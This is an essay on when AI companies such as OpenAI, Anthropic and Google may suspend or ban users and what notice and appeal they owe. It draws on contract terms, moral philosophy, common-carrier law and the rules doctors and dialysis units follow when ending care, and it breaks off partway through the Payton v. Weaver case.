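# When an AI provider may cut off a user, and what process it owes

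## What cutting off a user involves

AI services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on computers that the companies control, so a person can use them only while the company allows it. All three companies turn some people away, for reasons that include running scams, sharing a login and signing up from a country the company does not serve. Sometimes a company does so because it worries that the service is harming the user.

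A *provider* is the company that runs an AI service and controls who may use it. A *cut-off* is any act by a provider that ends or sharply reduces a particular person's access. Cut-offs range from ending one chat to closing an account that holds three years of work. A safeguard that would be excessive for ending a chat may be far too weak for closing an account.

### From a refusal to a ban

A refusal is the mildest response and does not count as a cut-off, because the user keeps full access and can ask for something else. A warning does not count either. OpenAI tells users that a warning "is a notice, not an immediate suspension", though further violations may bring restrictions or permanent deactivation. Anthropic also warns users whose prompts it believes break its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. Businesses use the API to send requests to the model from their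 own software. Anthropic bases their warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, so a business can receive warnings for what its customers type.

Closing a conversation is the smallest measure that takes something away from a user. It is a *restriction*, meaning a partial limit, as are a blocked feature, a weaker model or a time limit. When Claude ends a chat, the user loses almost nothing. Anthropic explains that the user can send no more messages in that chat but can start a new one, or go back, edit an earlier message and carry on from there. Anthropic kept the editing option because people might otherwise lose long conversations that matter to them.

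Limits on a feature, a model or the rate of use are more serious, because they last. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists throttling (slowing or capping someone's requests) and limiting among the steps the company may take when it only suspects a violation. The user keeps their stored chats but loses some future use, and a subscriber may still pay full price. Google says it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, its app for coding with AI agents, and then disables only that service, leaving Gmail and other products available (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). How serious this is depends on which services the person uses, since someone who uses Google only for Gemini loses access to everything they used it for.

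A *suspension* is the loss of the whole account for a time, or until the provider finishes a review. The user can't reach stored work but may get it back. In the case that prompted Google's statement, a developer named Noah posted on November 28, 2026 that Google had banned his account while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity. Other developers took this to mean that they could lose their email because of a Gemini subscription. Google answered that the ban had nothing to do with AI use and that an automated system for detecting hijacked accounts had made a mistake. Noah had his account back within a day, but as Sharma points out, he also had a viral post and a direct line to someone at Google DeepMind, and most people have only the appeal form. A partial limit can also spread widely when one company runs so many services. A second developer, Ed Andersen, said that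 trying to buy fried chicken with his phone had frozen his Google Payments account, which stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings, though he never said that he had lost the whole account.

A *ban* is the permanent loss of an account. Providers also call it termination or deactivation. The user can no longer use the account, but what happens to everything else tied to it varies.

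A user who is cut off may lose their stored chats. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to delete a user's material after ending their access, and give no right to an export. In practice, Anthropic lets users banned for breaking its Usage Policy log in and export their data, although the type of violation may limit what they can take. Some OpenAI users whose accounts were reported closed in early November 2026, including some with $200-a-month subscriptions, complained that they could no longer access saved chats and memories, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026). These reports are unverified. Memories are the facts and preferences that a chatbot stores about a user and draws on in later chats. Even a user who saves them all as text may have to set up the next service from scratch.

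Anthropic does not refund subscribers it bans for a violation, and OpenAI treats payments as non-refundable except where the law requires otherwise. None of the three companies' consumer terms covers work in progress. If access ends while an AI agent is halfway through rewriting a program, the files may be safe on the user's own computer, but the agent won't finish the job, and the user may also lose the conversation explaining the changes already made.

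Banning or suspending a whole organisation also affects members who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic sometimes pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, and the pause applies even to members whose own accounts are in good standing. Those members are offered a button to request a review. Employers have a similar power. Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, an organisation's administrator may gain control of an account that someone opened with a work email address. At OpenAI, the administrator can also remove the person's access.

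### Misuse, the user's own good and the end of a product

People often confuse three events that call for different treatment. One is a cut-off for *misuse*, which is use that breaks the provider's rules, whether or not it harms anyone. Sharing a password and building malware are both misuse. When a provider cuts off a user for misuse, it is accusing the user of breaking its rules, and the user may be able to show that the accusation is false.

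A provider may also act to protect a user from *unsafe reliance*, which is use that appears to harm the user, for example by feeding a delusion or replacing care they need. The user may have broken no rules. The provider is judging the condition of someone nobody at the company has met, and acting on that judgement may harm them. This risk is greatest for a *dependent user*, someone who would suffer serious loss or distress if access ended suddenly, whether or not their use is harmful. For example, a blind man who has a chatbot read him his post every morning is a dependent user, but his use is not unsafe.

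Closing a product for everyone is not strictly a cut-off, though a user who depends on the product might struggle to see the difference. The provider is not accusing any user of wrongdoing, so an appeal has little point. It helps users more to have time to prepare, a refund and a copy of their data.

The companies' rules cover misuse and closures fairly plainly but don't address unsafe reliance separately. OpenAI lists "violence and self-harm" among the common violations that can lead to deactivation. Google (2026), in its US terms of service, tells users not to abuse or harm others or themselves. A company can therefore treat a person in distress as a rule-breaker. At Anthropic, this also affects refunds. The company gives no refund to a subscriber it bans for a violation. If it ends a subscription "for any other reason", it refunds the unused part, provided the subscriber bought it on the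 company's website. Someone whom Anthropic cut off out of concern for their health should therefore get that refund, unless the company decided that what they had typed was a violation.

Some cut-offs have administrative causes that the user can usually prevent or fix. OpenAI may suspend access over a failed payment or an unfinished identity check, and it gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete an age check before disabling their accounts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic may close free accounts after a year of inactivity, with notice.

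### Who makes the decision

No staff could read every chat, so the first look usually falls to a *classifier*, a program that sorts messages or accounts by how likely they are to break a rule. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team that runs detection and monitoring, and the company also builds real-time safeguards into its products. An innocent user whom a detection system flags as a violator is a *false positive*. Noah was a false positive in a system meant to detect thieves.

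Often a human reviews the case only after the user complains. Users banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out a form asking the Safeguards team to investigate. OpenAI prefers appeals through a link in the email that announces the deactivation, and has a separate form for people who cannot access that email. Users cannot learn from the contract whether a human reviewed the case before the company closed the account. Anthropic's contract uses the phrase "we believe" and OpenAI's uses "we determine", but either phrase could describe a decision based on a classifier's score.

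The model itself can also end a conversation. Anthropic gave two Claude models this ability in August 2025, as part of exploratory work on whether AI systems might have a welfare of their own. Goa (2026) writes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the model should end a chat only as a last resort, after several refusals and attempts to redirect have failed, and never when users seem at risk of harming themselves or others. Under that exception, danger to the user is a reason to keep the conversation open, so anyone who argues for cutting people off for their own good has to explain why the same danger should sometimes justify ending it.

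Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) has since added provisions on abusive behaviour toward models, which a model can help enforce by ending a conversation. They apply from November 12, 2026 and cover sustained and needless cruelty, but not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the model may end extreme conversations both in the chat service and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Ending a chat doesn't affect the user's other conversations. Suspending or banning the account is a separate step that the company takes.

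### What the contracts reserve

*Notice* means telling a person that a measure is planned or has been taken, why, and how to contest it. An *appeal* is a request to have a decision reviewed by someone who can reverse it. The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals that end in a reversal. The three companies promise quite different amounts of notice.

Anthropic promises the least. It may suspend or terminate access "at any time without notice to you if we believe that you have breached" its terms. A broader clause lets it discontinue anyone's access, in whole or in part, without notice, and disclaims liability for doing so. The terms do refer users to Anthropic's support pages for appeals.

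OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to cut off a user if it determines that the person has broken the rules, that the law requires it, or that their use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". The last ground does not require that any harm has happened. The contract includes a right of appeal, but OpenAI does not promise notice before it suspends someone for a breach.

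Google promises more. Before it acts, it will give "advance notice when reasonably possible", describe the reason, and let the user clarify the issue and fix it. A breach must also be material or repeated to justify suspension, unless another ground applies, such as harm to someone. Google doesn't promise notice where giving it would cause harm or liability, break the law or an official order, or compromise an investigation or the security or operation of its services. Most serious misuse would fall under at least one of these exceptions, so the promise is most useful to users whose offence is minor or whose case is a misunderstanding.

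Google (2026) words the exceptions differently for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It may skip notice where it "reasonably" believes that giving notice would do one of those things. This wording allows for an honest mistake, but a court can test whether Google's belief was reasonable. These users can bring a dispute in their local courts, while Americans must go to court in Santa Clara County, California.

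All three companies generally promise customers more when they close a product than when they cut off someone they accuse of wrongdoing. When closing a product, OpenAI promises advance notice and a refund for unused prepaid services. Google promises reasonable notice, except in urgent situations, and a chance to export data. Anthropic says only that it will "strive" to give reasonable notice. There is a decent reason for part of the gap, since a week's warning would give a scammer another week to operate. But users accused by mistake lose the same protections.

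A wrongly banned user wouldn't get much in damages either, so for nearly everyone the only practical remedy is an appeal. As far as the law allows, Anthropic caps damages at $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever is greater. OpenAI's cap is $100 or twelve months of payments, and Google's in the United States is $200 or twelve months of fees.

These documents set out what the companies may do, which can be harsher than what they usually do. For instance, Anthropic's support page describes warnings to users, but its contract allows the company to cut off a user without warning.

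### Three older practices

Other institutions have had much longer than AI providers to work out when they may turn a person away. Doctors sometimes dismiss patients for violence, missed appointments or a breakdown of trust. Medical ethics allows this but forbids *abandonment*, which means ending care a patient still needs without giving them enough notice to find it elsewhere.

The duty to treat emergencies is narrower and harder to avoid. In the United States, most hospitals with an emergency department must examine anyone who arrives asking for care and stabilise those in an emergency, whether or not they can pay.

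The law of fair hearings governs what a public body must do before, or soon after, it takes something from a person, such as a welfare benefit or a place at a state school. It covers what notice the person should get, who should hear their side, and when. A related idea from public law is *proportionality*, the requirement that a measure serve its aim, be the mildest one that does so, and not do more harm than good. By that test, a permanent ban needs a better justification than closing a chat, and a provider that could have solved the problem by blocking one feature has to explain why it closed the whole account.

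## Whether a provider owes anything to a user it wants to drop

In most trades, a business may stop serving a customer without giving a reason, as long as it does not break discrimination law. This freedom is a sensible starting point for arguing that an AI company owes nothing to a user it wants to drop. Each answer uses the company's computing power, and a user may involve the company in things it wants no part of. Users have the same freedom. A subscriber can cancel Claude out of boredom, and nobody thinks the subscriber owes Anthropic an explanation.

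The user has also agreed to terms that let the company end access, and can switch to another provider. Someone OpenAI drops, for example, can open a Gemini account the same day.

The case for letting providers drop users freely has limits. Losing three years of stored work hurts a subscriber far more than losing one subscriber hurts a company, so it isn't obvious that both should be equally free to walk away. Having a power also doesn't justify every use of it. Many American employers may dismiss staff at any time, but it is still cruel to fire someone at their mother's funeral. Nor is the freedom to pick customers especially old. In *Deplatforming* (2023), the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman cites research by Joseph Singer suggesting that, before the Civil War, American law probably required every business open to the public to serve whoever came.

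Anyone who claims that a provider owes a duty to a user it wants to drop must show what creates that duty. It might arise from reliance the company encouraged, the user's vulnerability, help already under way, or the company's control of something people need.

### Reliance that the company encouraged

AI companies want people to rely on them. They sell subscriptions and build memory features that make a chatbot more useful the longer someone stays. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon tries to explain when encouraging an expectation creates an obligation. He disagrees with David Hume, who argued that promises bind people only because a society has a convention of promising. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, and each has lost a hunting weapon on the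 other's side. Scanlon thinks that they can bind themselves to return the weapons even though they share no convention. A stranger who got his own weapon back and then left without returning the other's would wrong him.

Scanlon traces the duty to keep a promise to what he calls Principle F, for fidelity, which Lewinsohn quotes in full in *Limited Assurance* (2021). The principle applies when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants this assurance, intending to give it, and having good reason to think that B now has it. B must also know all this, and A must know that B knows. A is then obliged to do the thing unless B releases A or A has some special justification.

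Hardly any cut-off breaks this principle. A provider that sold a year's access in advance might come close, since the buyer wants to be sure of that year, but its contract probably allows it to end access sooner. Lewinsohn also doubts that reassurance short of a promise binds anyone. In one example, a high-school senior named Jacob calms his worried father by listing his reasons for not joining the army: he objects to the war, he has bad shins, and he is in love. He makes no promise, and he enlists later when those reasons no longer hold. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob has broken no obligation to his father, though he would have if he had given his word. A chief executive who tells users that a companion feature will stay because it is so popular is in much the same position.

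Scanlon's weaker principles fit AI companies better. According to Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), only Principle F requires people to do what they led someone to expect. A warning or compensation can satisfy the others. Under one of these, if I have led you to expect something, even through carelessness, and have good reason to believe that you will lose a lot if it doesn't happen, I must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss.

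An AI company could follow this principle and still drop any user, as long as it gave them a warning, time to move and a copy of their work, or paid them instead. The claim to this treatment is strongest for subscribers who built their work around the service with the company's encouragement and for developers whose products run on its models, and very weak for someone who signed up last week.

Critics have long accused theories like Scanlon's of being circular. On these theories, a promise binds because the other person expects you to keep it, but the other person expects you to keep it because it binds. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but thinks his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. The circularity objection mostly doesn't apply to AI users, because they expect the service to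 continue because the company makes money from it, whatever it may owe them.

Scanlon discusses a harder case, in which a friend has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If obligations come from expectations, the friend seems to owe nothing. By the same reasoning, an AI company that constantly banned people without warning would teach its users to expect no better, and would then owe them less than a company with a good record would. A harsh contract would also lower the expectations of anyone who read it, and so reduce what the company owed them.

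Mills, in *A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance* (2024), argues that written terms don't capture the whole relationship between a social media company and its users. They trade a service for data and attention over a long period, and their expectations keep changing in ways no contract could fully cover. Mills would have courts hold the companies to duties of fairness and diligence, but not interfere with decisions made in good faith. The argument applies fairly well to AI, since people also use chatbots for years under contracts that cover little of ordinary practice. Such duties would help a user who was banned carelessly or arbitrarily, but not one whose provider had acted honestly and considered the decision.

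### Vulnerability to the company's choices

The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks a duty can arise even if the stronger side never said anything to create it. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he argues that people owe more to their children, patients and friends than to strangers because their choices heavily affect the interests of these groups, rather than because they took on the duties voluntarily, which is the usual explanation. On his view, anyone whose choices can badly affect another person's interests has a special responsibility to protect those interests, and the responsibility grows with the size of the effect.

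Goodin's view would help dependent users most. A blind man who has a chatbot read him his post would lose some of his independence if his account closed. On this view, the company's responsibility to him depends on how much he would lose and whether anyone else could step in, not on its contract or whether it ever advertised to blind people. Someone who uses the same chatbot for recipes has almost no claim. The company could meet its responsibility to the blind man by helping him move to another service before closing his account.

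But people can make themselves vulnerable to someone who never asked for it. A man who plans his week around the pianist at his local café may be miserable when the café stops having music, but surely the café doesn't have to keep the pianist on for him. An AI company has far more customers than a café, and it can't tell which of them have arranged their lives around it without watching them closely, which they might dislike even more than being dropped. Relatives, doctors and public services may also be better able to help.

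Goodin's account of exploitation narrows the claim. Goodin thinks dependence is most open to exploitation when one side has much more power, the weaker side needs something from the stronger to protect a vital interest, no one else can supply it, and the stronger side can withhold it at will. AI companies' contracts already give them that sort of discretion, but most users have other suppliers and no vital interest at stake. Users who do have a vital interest at stake deserve more care, especially if the company helped create their dependence by designing a companion that is hard to leave.

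### Help already under way

Starting to help someone and then stopping often seems worse than never starting. Suppose a swimmer sets out to rescue a drowning man, and everyone else stays on the beach because help is on its way. The swimmer reaches the man, takes hold of him and then lets go. That seems worse than if the swimmer had stayed on the beach too. If so, a company that could have refused someone at sign-up may not be free to drop the same person a year later.

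In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) examines the most serious cases, in which someone dies when the help stops. McMahan's test depends on who provided the help, whether it still required something from the helper, and who caused the need for it. Suppose a woman has let doctors connect a sick man to her body to keep him alive. McMahan thinks that she lets him die of his illness if she disconnects herself, but that a stranger who disconnects him without her permission kills him. McMahan treats a life-support machine the same way if it keeps using its owner's resources, even if it needs no further effort from the owner.

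By this test, most cut-offs count as ceasing to help, because a chatbot runs on the company's computers and every reply costs it money. The test therefore gives little support for a duty to keep serving the user. If the company made the user dependent, McMahan would still describe the final disconnection as letting harm happen, but the company would be to blame for the harm because of what it did earlier. Deleting the user's own writing is different, because the company is then destroying something of the user's, not just withholding something of its own.

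Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that the test is circular, because asking whether the resources properly belong to the helper already means asking whether the helper may take them away. They think disconnecting the man causes his death, whoever does it, but they don't conclude that it is wrong. They think the difference between causing a death and allowing one doesn't matter morally, and they find it absurd that someone could be free never to give a kind of help but not free to stop giving it. McMahan also suspects that the intuitions behind the distinction are less well grounded than one would like. So the fact that help is under way can't by itself support much of a duty.

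In one of Persson and Savulescu's examples, a patient's body has adapted so thoroughly to a drug that he would die of shock, not of his disease, if doctors stopped it. They use the case to argue that causing a death is sometimes permissible, but it also shows that stopping help can cause harm that would not have happened if the help had never begun. For AI, this means comparing a user who is cut off with someone who never opened an account. A student who loses the chatbot that corrected her essays is roughly back where she started. But a man who gave up his therapist and most of his friends for a chatbot is worse off after losing it than if he had never tried it. The company often won't know he did this, but if it did know, or if it encouraged him, it should withdraw gradually, much as a doctor must not drop a patient in the middle of treatment.

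### Control of a service people need

If a town has one ferry and the ferryman refuses to carry a farmer he dislikes, the farmer can't get to market. Medieval English judges dealt with this problem by requiring ferries, mills, blacksmiths and inns to serve everyone who came. Sitaraman's history of transport, communications, energy and banking in America suggests that a similar rule for technology companies would not end most bans, though some of its supporters expect it to. Sitaraman finds that the law generally required businesses in those industries to serve the public, but let them turn people away for a good reason.

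The good reasons for refusing a customer stayed much the same for a long time. An innkeeper could refuse a guest when the inn was full or the guest wouldn't pay. In 1837 a court sided with an innkeeper who had shut out a quarrelsome stagecoach driver, and said that innkeepers did not have to wait for a fight to start. But the lawyer Bruce Wyman, who surveyed the cases in 1911, concluded that a customer could not be refused just for being disagreeable, ill-mannered or immoral. In 1945 a New York court held that a telephone company could not refuse service on mere suspicion, or because the customer did something illegal that didn't involve the telephone.

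Shutting someone out completely needed more justification than blocking one kind of use. In 1897 a federal court in Kentucky considered an order stopping all mail to a man the Postmaster General accused of running an illegal lottery by post. The court held that the government could keep fraudulent letters out of the mail but could not cut him off from the post altogether without a fair process.

Customers also got more protection when they needed a service more. Sitaraman distinguishes essential services, whose loss can kill, from services that carry speech and from commercial services such as transport and banking. Massachusetts forbids utilities to cut off a home's heating between November 15 and March 15. During the rest of the year, a utility needs the regulator's approval to cut off a household that is short of money and includes a baby or someone seriously ill. Airline passengers have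 no comparable protection, and a pilot can remove one for seeming disruptive without investigating first.

Historically, a company's terms of service didn't settle whether it had to serve all comers. Wisconsin's supreme court held in 1858 that a gas company could make customers accept its rules, but only if the rules were reasonable. One American appeals court has reasoned that social media companies are not open to all comers because users must accept their terms. Sitaraman thinks the history shows this reasoning is mistaken.

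An AI company that followed this tradition would publish its grounds for exclusion and connect them to the use of the service. It would normally warn people before excluding them, and it would want sound evidence before banning anyone. It would also offer a way back, such as those Sitaraman describes, which include exclusions that end after a fixed time, exclusions that end once the person shows that they have changed, and readmission with tighter limits or closer monitoring. Unlike the reliance argument, this tradition would give these protections even to someone who signed up yesterday.

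### Whether AI services are like railways and banks

Several large companies offer similar chatbots, and a person banned from one can join another, so no chatbot user is in the farmer's position. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find that parts of the AI supply chain are highly concentrated. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, warns that companies already dominant in chips, cloud computing and operating systems could come to dominate AI services as well. But weak competition in chips makes little difference to a banned user while several companies that buy the chips still want customers. It could matter a great deal to a start-up whose model supplier is also its competitor. American law has generally not let railways or telephone companies shut out their rivals, so such a start-up would have one of the better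 claims to continued service.

Switching providers is much harder for some users than for others. Someone who asks for recipes can move in minutes, but a business that has built its work around one model cannot. Botcrawl's *Claude Suspends 60+ Belo Accounts* describes stalled work and confusion at Belo, a company that lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts because of a false positive and later got them back. Other AI services were available the whole time, but they don't help much in the short run if a company's work and its staff's habits are tied to one provider.

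Stored memory makes a chatbot harder to leave the longer someone uses it. Users who can export their chats and saved preferences can give them to another chatbot, which for most people removes much of the loss. An export doesn't help someone who is attached to the particular way a companion talks. Stored memory is therefore a strong reason to require providers to offer exports, but usually a weak reason to make them continue the service.

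Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, also give users an option that railway passengers never had. A person who runs one on their own computer can't lose it to a ban. The largest models need hardware that few people own, but hosting companies will run them for a fee. Open-weight models may not match the best closed ones, but many are good enough to summarise a letter or keep someone company.

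The comparison with essential services is weak for most individuals, but much stronger for a disabled person whose daily tools all depend on one account and who can't easily set up a replacement.

Some critics of AI bans compare them to debanking, in which a bank closes a customer's account, often with little explanation. The comparison is fair for how bans happen, since in both cases people may get no warning and may struggle to learn what they did wrong or to correct a mistake. But the consequences are less alike. American banks usually check applicants against records kept by agencies such as ChexSystems, and Sitaraman cites reports that one flagged incident can keep a person from opening an account for five years. Someone without an account may have to go to a cheque-casher and pay two sets of fees just to pay a bill. A person who loses access to Claude can still use ChatGPT, and doesn't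 need either one to pay bills.

That could change if AI companies began to share lists of banned users. Major airlines have called for a common list of unruly passengers, whom every carrier would refuse. If AI companies had a list like that, a user banned by one company's mistake could not turn to its rivals instead.

### What a duty would cost other people

A provider must weigh any duty to a user against its duties to everyone else. In 1939 the highest court in Massachusetts considered the case of a woman who broke her leg when a drunk man pushed her on a streetcar. The operator had known he was drunk. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the operator had been negligent in letting him ride, because a carrier must refuse passengers who are likely to hurt others. Goodin's theory supports a similar conclusion. The targets of a scam are also vulnerable to the AI company's choices,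 and they never agreed to its terms. If a company has good evidence that someone is using its model to rob pensioners, it should stop him at once.

This argument only helps the company when there is a victim. It does little to justify dropping a lonely user who talks to a chatbot all night and threatens nobody. In that case, the company has to show that the user would be better off without access.

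A duty to continue could also hurt the people who most need protection. If a company can't easily drop a risky user, it has a reason not to accept one. It might ask about depression on the sign-up form, or refuse everyone under 25. Sitaraman notes that banks may already screen out people who are unlikely to be profitable. A company could also raise its price until unwanted customers left, which is partly why governments came to regulate railway and utility prices.

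The more a provider owes a distressed user, the more reason it has to screen for distress. A provider might well start screening if it had to keep serving such a user for six months, but it would gain almost nothing from screening if it only had to give two weeks' warning and a copy of the chats.

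## How doctors may end care, and what carries over

American doctors may turn away a new patient for almost any reason, but once they have started treating someone they can't simply stop. AI companies, by contrast, let nearly anyone sign up but reserve the right to cut them off later without warning.

*Right to Choose Patients and Duty Not to Neglect* (Lagay, 2001) shows that the American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, recognized a duty not to abandon patients before it recognized a right to choose them. Its first ethics code, in 1847, said a doctor ought not to abandon a patient because the case seemed incurable, and stated no right to choose patients. The AMA added that right in 1912, except in emergencies, and in the same revision told doctors who wanted to leave a case to give the patient enough notice to find someone else. An AMA pamphlet of 1936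 defended the right to choose as the counterpart of the patient's own freedom, and distinguished doctors from a "common carrier" such as a railroad. The profession thus rejected the duty to serve everyone that traditionally applied to ferries and inns, but accepted a duty to existing patients.

A doctor's freedom to refuse patients can have ugly results. In *Hurley v. Eddingfield* (1901), which Pope assigns in *Treatment Relationship Reading Packet*, an Indiana doctor refused to visit a dying man and gave no reason. The state's supreme court held that he had no duty to go.

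### Notice and transfer

The current American rule is Opinion 1.1.5 of the AMA's code, *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship*. It rests on the doctor's fiduciary responsibility to put the patient's interests first. The doctor should mention anything likely to interrupt care at the start of the relationship. A doctor who is thinking of withdrawing must give the patient enough notice to find another doctor, and must help with the transfer when appropriate. The AMA added the part about transfer in 2016 because it saw a gap in its guidance.

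The opinion doesn't set a number of days' notice. According to the AMA teaching case *Terminating the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2005), some states require 30 days, while in others the period depends on the patient and the situation. If a doctor in the next office is willing to take over, the time needed to transfer the records may be enough. A patient who is hard to place with another doctor needs longer, and one who takes opioids may also need a gradual taper. The case also recommends giving the patient time to accept the news emotionally and setting a clear date on which the doctor's responsibility ends.

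Opinion 1.1.5 doesn't require a doctor to have a good reason for ending care, but the teaching case sets a higher standard for how a doctor should behave. Its patient, Mr Jones, has diabetes, has gained ten pounds and doesn't always refill his prescriptions. His doctor has a waiting list and is tempted to replace him. The doctor shouldn't tell Mr Jones to find someone else immediately, or have the front desk refuse him appointments. A letter suggesting another doctor would be acceptable, but the best option is to ask him in for a talk, because the problem may come from a misunderstanding and they may find a way to continue.

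Patients who don't understand why a doctor dropped them may feel punished and hesitate to look for care elsewhere. The same could easily happen to someone who has been telling a chatbot about their depression and finds their account closed. They might conclude that they had said something shameful, and tell nobody else.

### When leaving becomes abandonment

American courts allow patients to claim damages for abandonment. The patient generally has to show that the doctor had taken them on and then ended the relationship without their agreement while they still needed care. They must also show that they had no reasonable notice or chance to find another doctor, and that this harmed them. Many claims fail because the patient can't show harm. A patient who is shocked but finds a new doctor the next morning probably has no case, and most banned chatbot users would be in a similar position.

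Pope's example of a bad termination is *Ricks v. Budge* (1937). A Utah doctor who had been treating a man's badly infected hand refused to continue until the man paid an old bill. The man had to go to another hospital and later lost a finger. The doctor could have refused to take him as a new patient because of the debt, but he couldn't stop treating him for that reason while the hand was still infected.

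A doctor can also abandon a patient without dismissing them. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Law and the Physician* (1993) describes an appointment clerk who won't let a patient speak to the medical staff, or who books the appointment too far ahead to be useful. An AI company could do something similar, and still truthfully say it hadn't banned the user, by throttling an account until it was useless.

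### British doctors need a reason

British doctors have less discretion. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates them, allows a doctor to end the relationship only when a breakdown of trust means the doctor can't provide good clinical care. The GMC's *Ending your professional relationship with a patient* lists violence, theft, sexual behaviour towards the doctor and persistently unreasonable conduct as examples. A doctor may not drop a patient solely because they complained or because their treatment is expensive. Elsewhere in its standards, the GMC also bars doctors from refusing treatment because the patient's choices contributed to the illness.

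Except in cases such as violence, the doctor should first tell the patient that the relationship is at risk and why, try to repair it, and discuss the problem with an experienced colleague, an employer or the body that commissions the service. If the relationship still ends, the doctor must give reasons, in writing where practical, and pass on the medical records promptly. Patients who can't arrange their own care must have it arranged for them. The doctor must keep the records free of anything that could unfairly prejudice the patient's future treatment.

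General practices in England also have contractual duties when they remove a patient from their list. *The National Health Service (General Medical Services Contracts) Regulations 2015* require a practice to have reasonable grounds that are unrelated to characteristics such as disability, race or medical condition. The practice must write to NHS England and the patient, and give the patient its specific reasons. It must normally also have warned the patient within the previous 12 months, according to *Removing a patient from the practice*, guidance from Londonwide LMCs, the committees that represent London's family doctors. There are exceptions, such as when a warning would be harmful.

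Two of the British rules address measures that are too broad. The MDU's *Removing patients from a GP practice list*, advice from a body that defends doctors in legal disputes, says that a patient who has fallen out with one doctor can often stay at the practice and see another. The GMC tells doctors not to drop a patient's relatives simply because of the patient's behaviour. An AI company that paused a whole organisation's access over one member's conduct would do roughly what that rule forbids.

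These protections don't always work. The health service ombudsman, who investigates patients' complaints, has raised concerns about removals several times in recent years, as Wessex LMCs' *Removing Patients from GP Practice Lists at the Contractor's Request* acknowledges.

### Dialysis, where a dropped patient may die

Notice only helps a patient if someone else will take them. People whose kidneys have failed can't count on that. They need a machine to clean their blood, usually two or three times a week, and without it they die. If the nearest dialysis unit drops a patient and the others have heard that he throws things, he may spend the thirty days' notice calling them without finding one that will take him.

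The United States has a federal rule for this, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 494.180 Condition*. It is among the Code of Federal Regulations' conditions for Medicare coverage, so a unit that ignores it puts its payments from the government's main health insurance programme at risk. A unit may discharge or transfer a patient against their will on only four grounds:

- the patient or insurer no longer pays for the treatment;
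- the unit is closing;
- the unit can no longer meet the patient's documented medical needs;
- the patient's behaviour is so disruptive and abusive that it seriously impairs the unit's ability to deliver care or to operate.

Before using the last ground, the unit must reassess the patient. The team must then record the problems and its attempts to solve them. It must also give 30 days' notice to the patient and the local ESRD Network, one of the regional bodies that oversee dialysis. Both the unit's medical director and the patient's own doctor must sign the order. The team must contact another unit, try to place the patient there, and record the attempt. It must also notify the state agency that inspects the unit.

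A unit may use a shorter procedure if there is an immediate severe threat to other people's health or safety. Under the *Dialysis Facility Involuntary Discharge Guidelines* (2024) from IPRO, which runs several of the Networks, a weapon or a credible threat qualifies, but verbal abuse doesn't. The unit must also explain its decision afterwards. Quality Insights' *Involuntary Discharge & Transfer Packet*, which other Networks use, requires it to send in the paperwork within 48 hours.

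*Exploring Healthcare Paradoxes in Hospital Haemodialysis* cites a survey in which 36% of dialysis patients ended sessions early and 18% skipped them. Leaving early harms only the patient, but arriving late can disrupt other patients' treatment, and a few patients threaten or attack staff. A unit can't discharge a patient just for failing to follow medical advice. Alliant Health's *General Guidelines for the Involuntary Discharge (IVD) Process* (2016) explain that such patients are already at high risk of illness and death, which is a reason to keep treating them.

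This does not apply directly to unsafe reliance, where a company may have reason to cut off a user who is harming only himself. Dialysis helps a patient even if he skips sessions, while more time with a chatbot may harm a user whose delusion it is reinforcing. The ethicist John Banja says in *Act ethically when ending patient-physician relationship* (2012) that doctors can, and many would say should, end a relationship when they can no longer help, but that they must not abandon the patient. A company could follow the same advice by stopping the harmful kind of use and leaving the rest of the account open.

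The federal rule has a serious gap, because it requires a dialysis unit only to try to place the patient elsewhere. If no other unit accepts him, he may end up going to emergency rooms whenever the poisons in his blood reach a dangerous level.

### Brenda Payton and Dr Weaver

That happened to Brenda Payton decades before the present rule. *Payton v. Weaver*, a 1982 California Court of Appeal decision, describes her as a 35-year-old woman who lived alone in public housing in West Oakland on $356 a month. She had been addicted to heroin and barbiturates for more than 15 years. John Weaver, a kidney specialist she called "the man between me and death", had treated her since 1975, when her body rejected a transplanted kidney.

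In December 1978 Weaver told her by letter that he would no longer let her use his outpatient clinic, citing her drug use, her refusal to follow her diet and prescriptions, and the disruption she caused. Two other hospitals turned her down. Weaver kept her alive with emergency dialysis for several months, and wrote again in April 1979. She sued, and they settled on terms that Weaver would continue treating her if she kept her appointments, stayed off drugs and alcohol, followed her diet and cooperated with her carers. She later agreed to counselling too.

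The trial court found that she had broken every condition. She bought barbiturates on the street at least twice a week, gained as much as 15 kilograms between treatments, and needed emergency hospital care 30 times in 11 months, mainly because she missed appointments. The unit treated several patients at once, and staff said she arrived drunk or drugged, screamed, and pulled the needle out of her leg so that blood sprayed. In March 1980 Weaver gave notice for the third time. He sent her a list of every dialysis provider in San Francisco and the East Bay, and offered to help her lawyer find her a provider.

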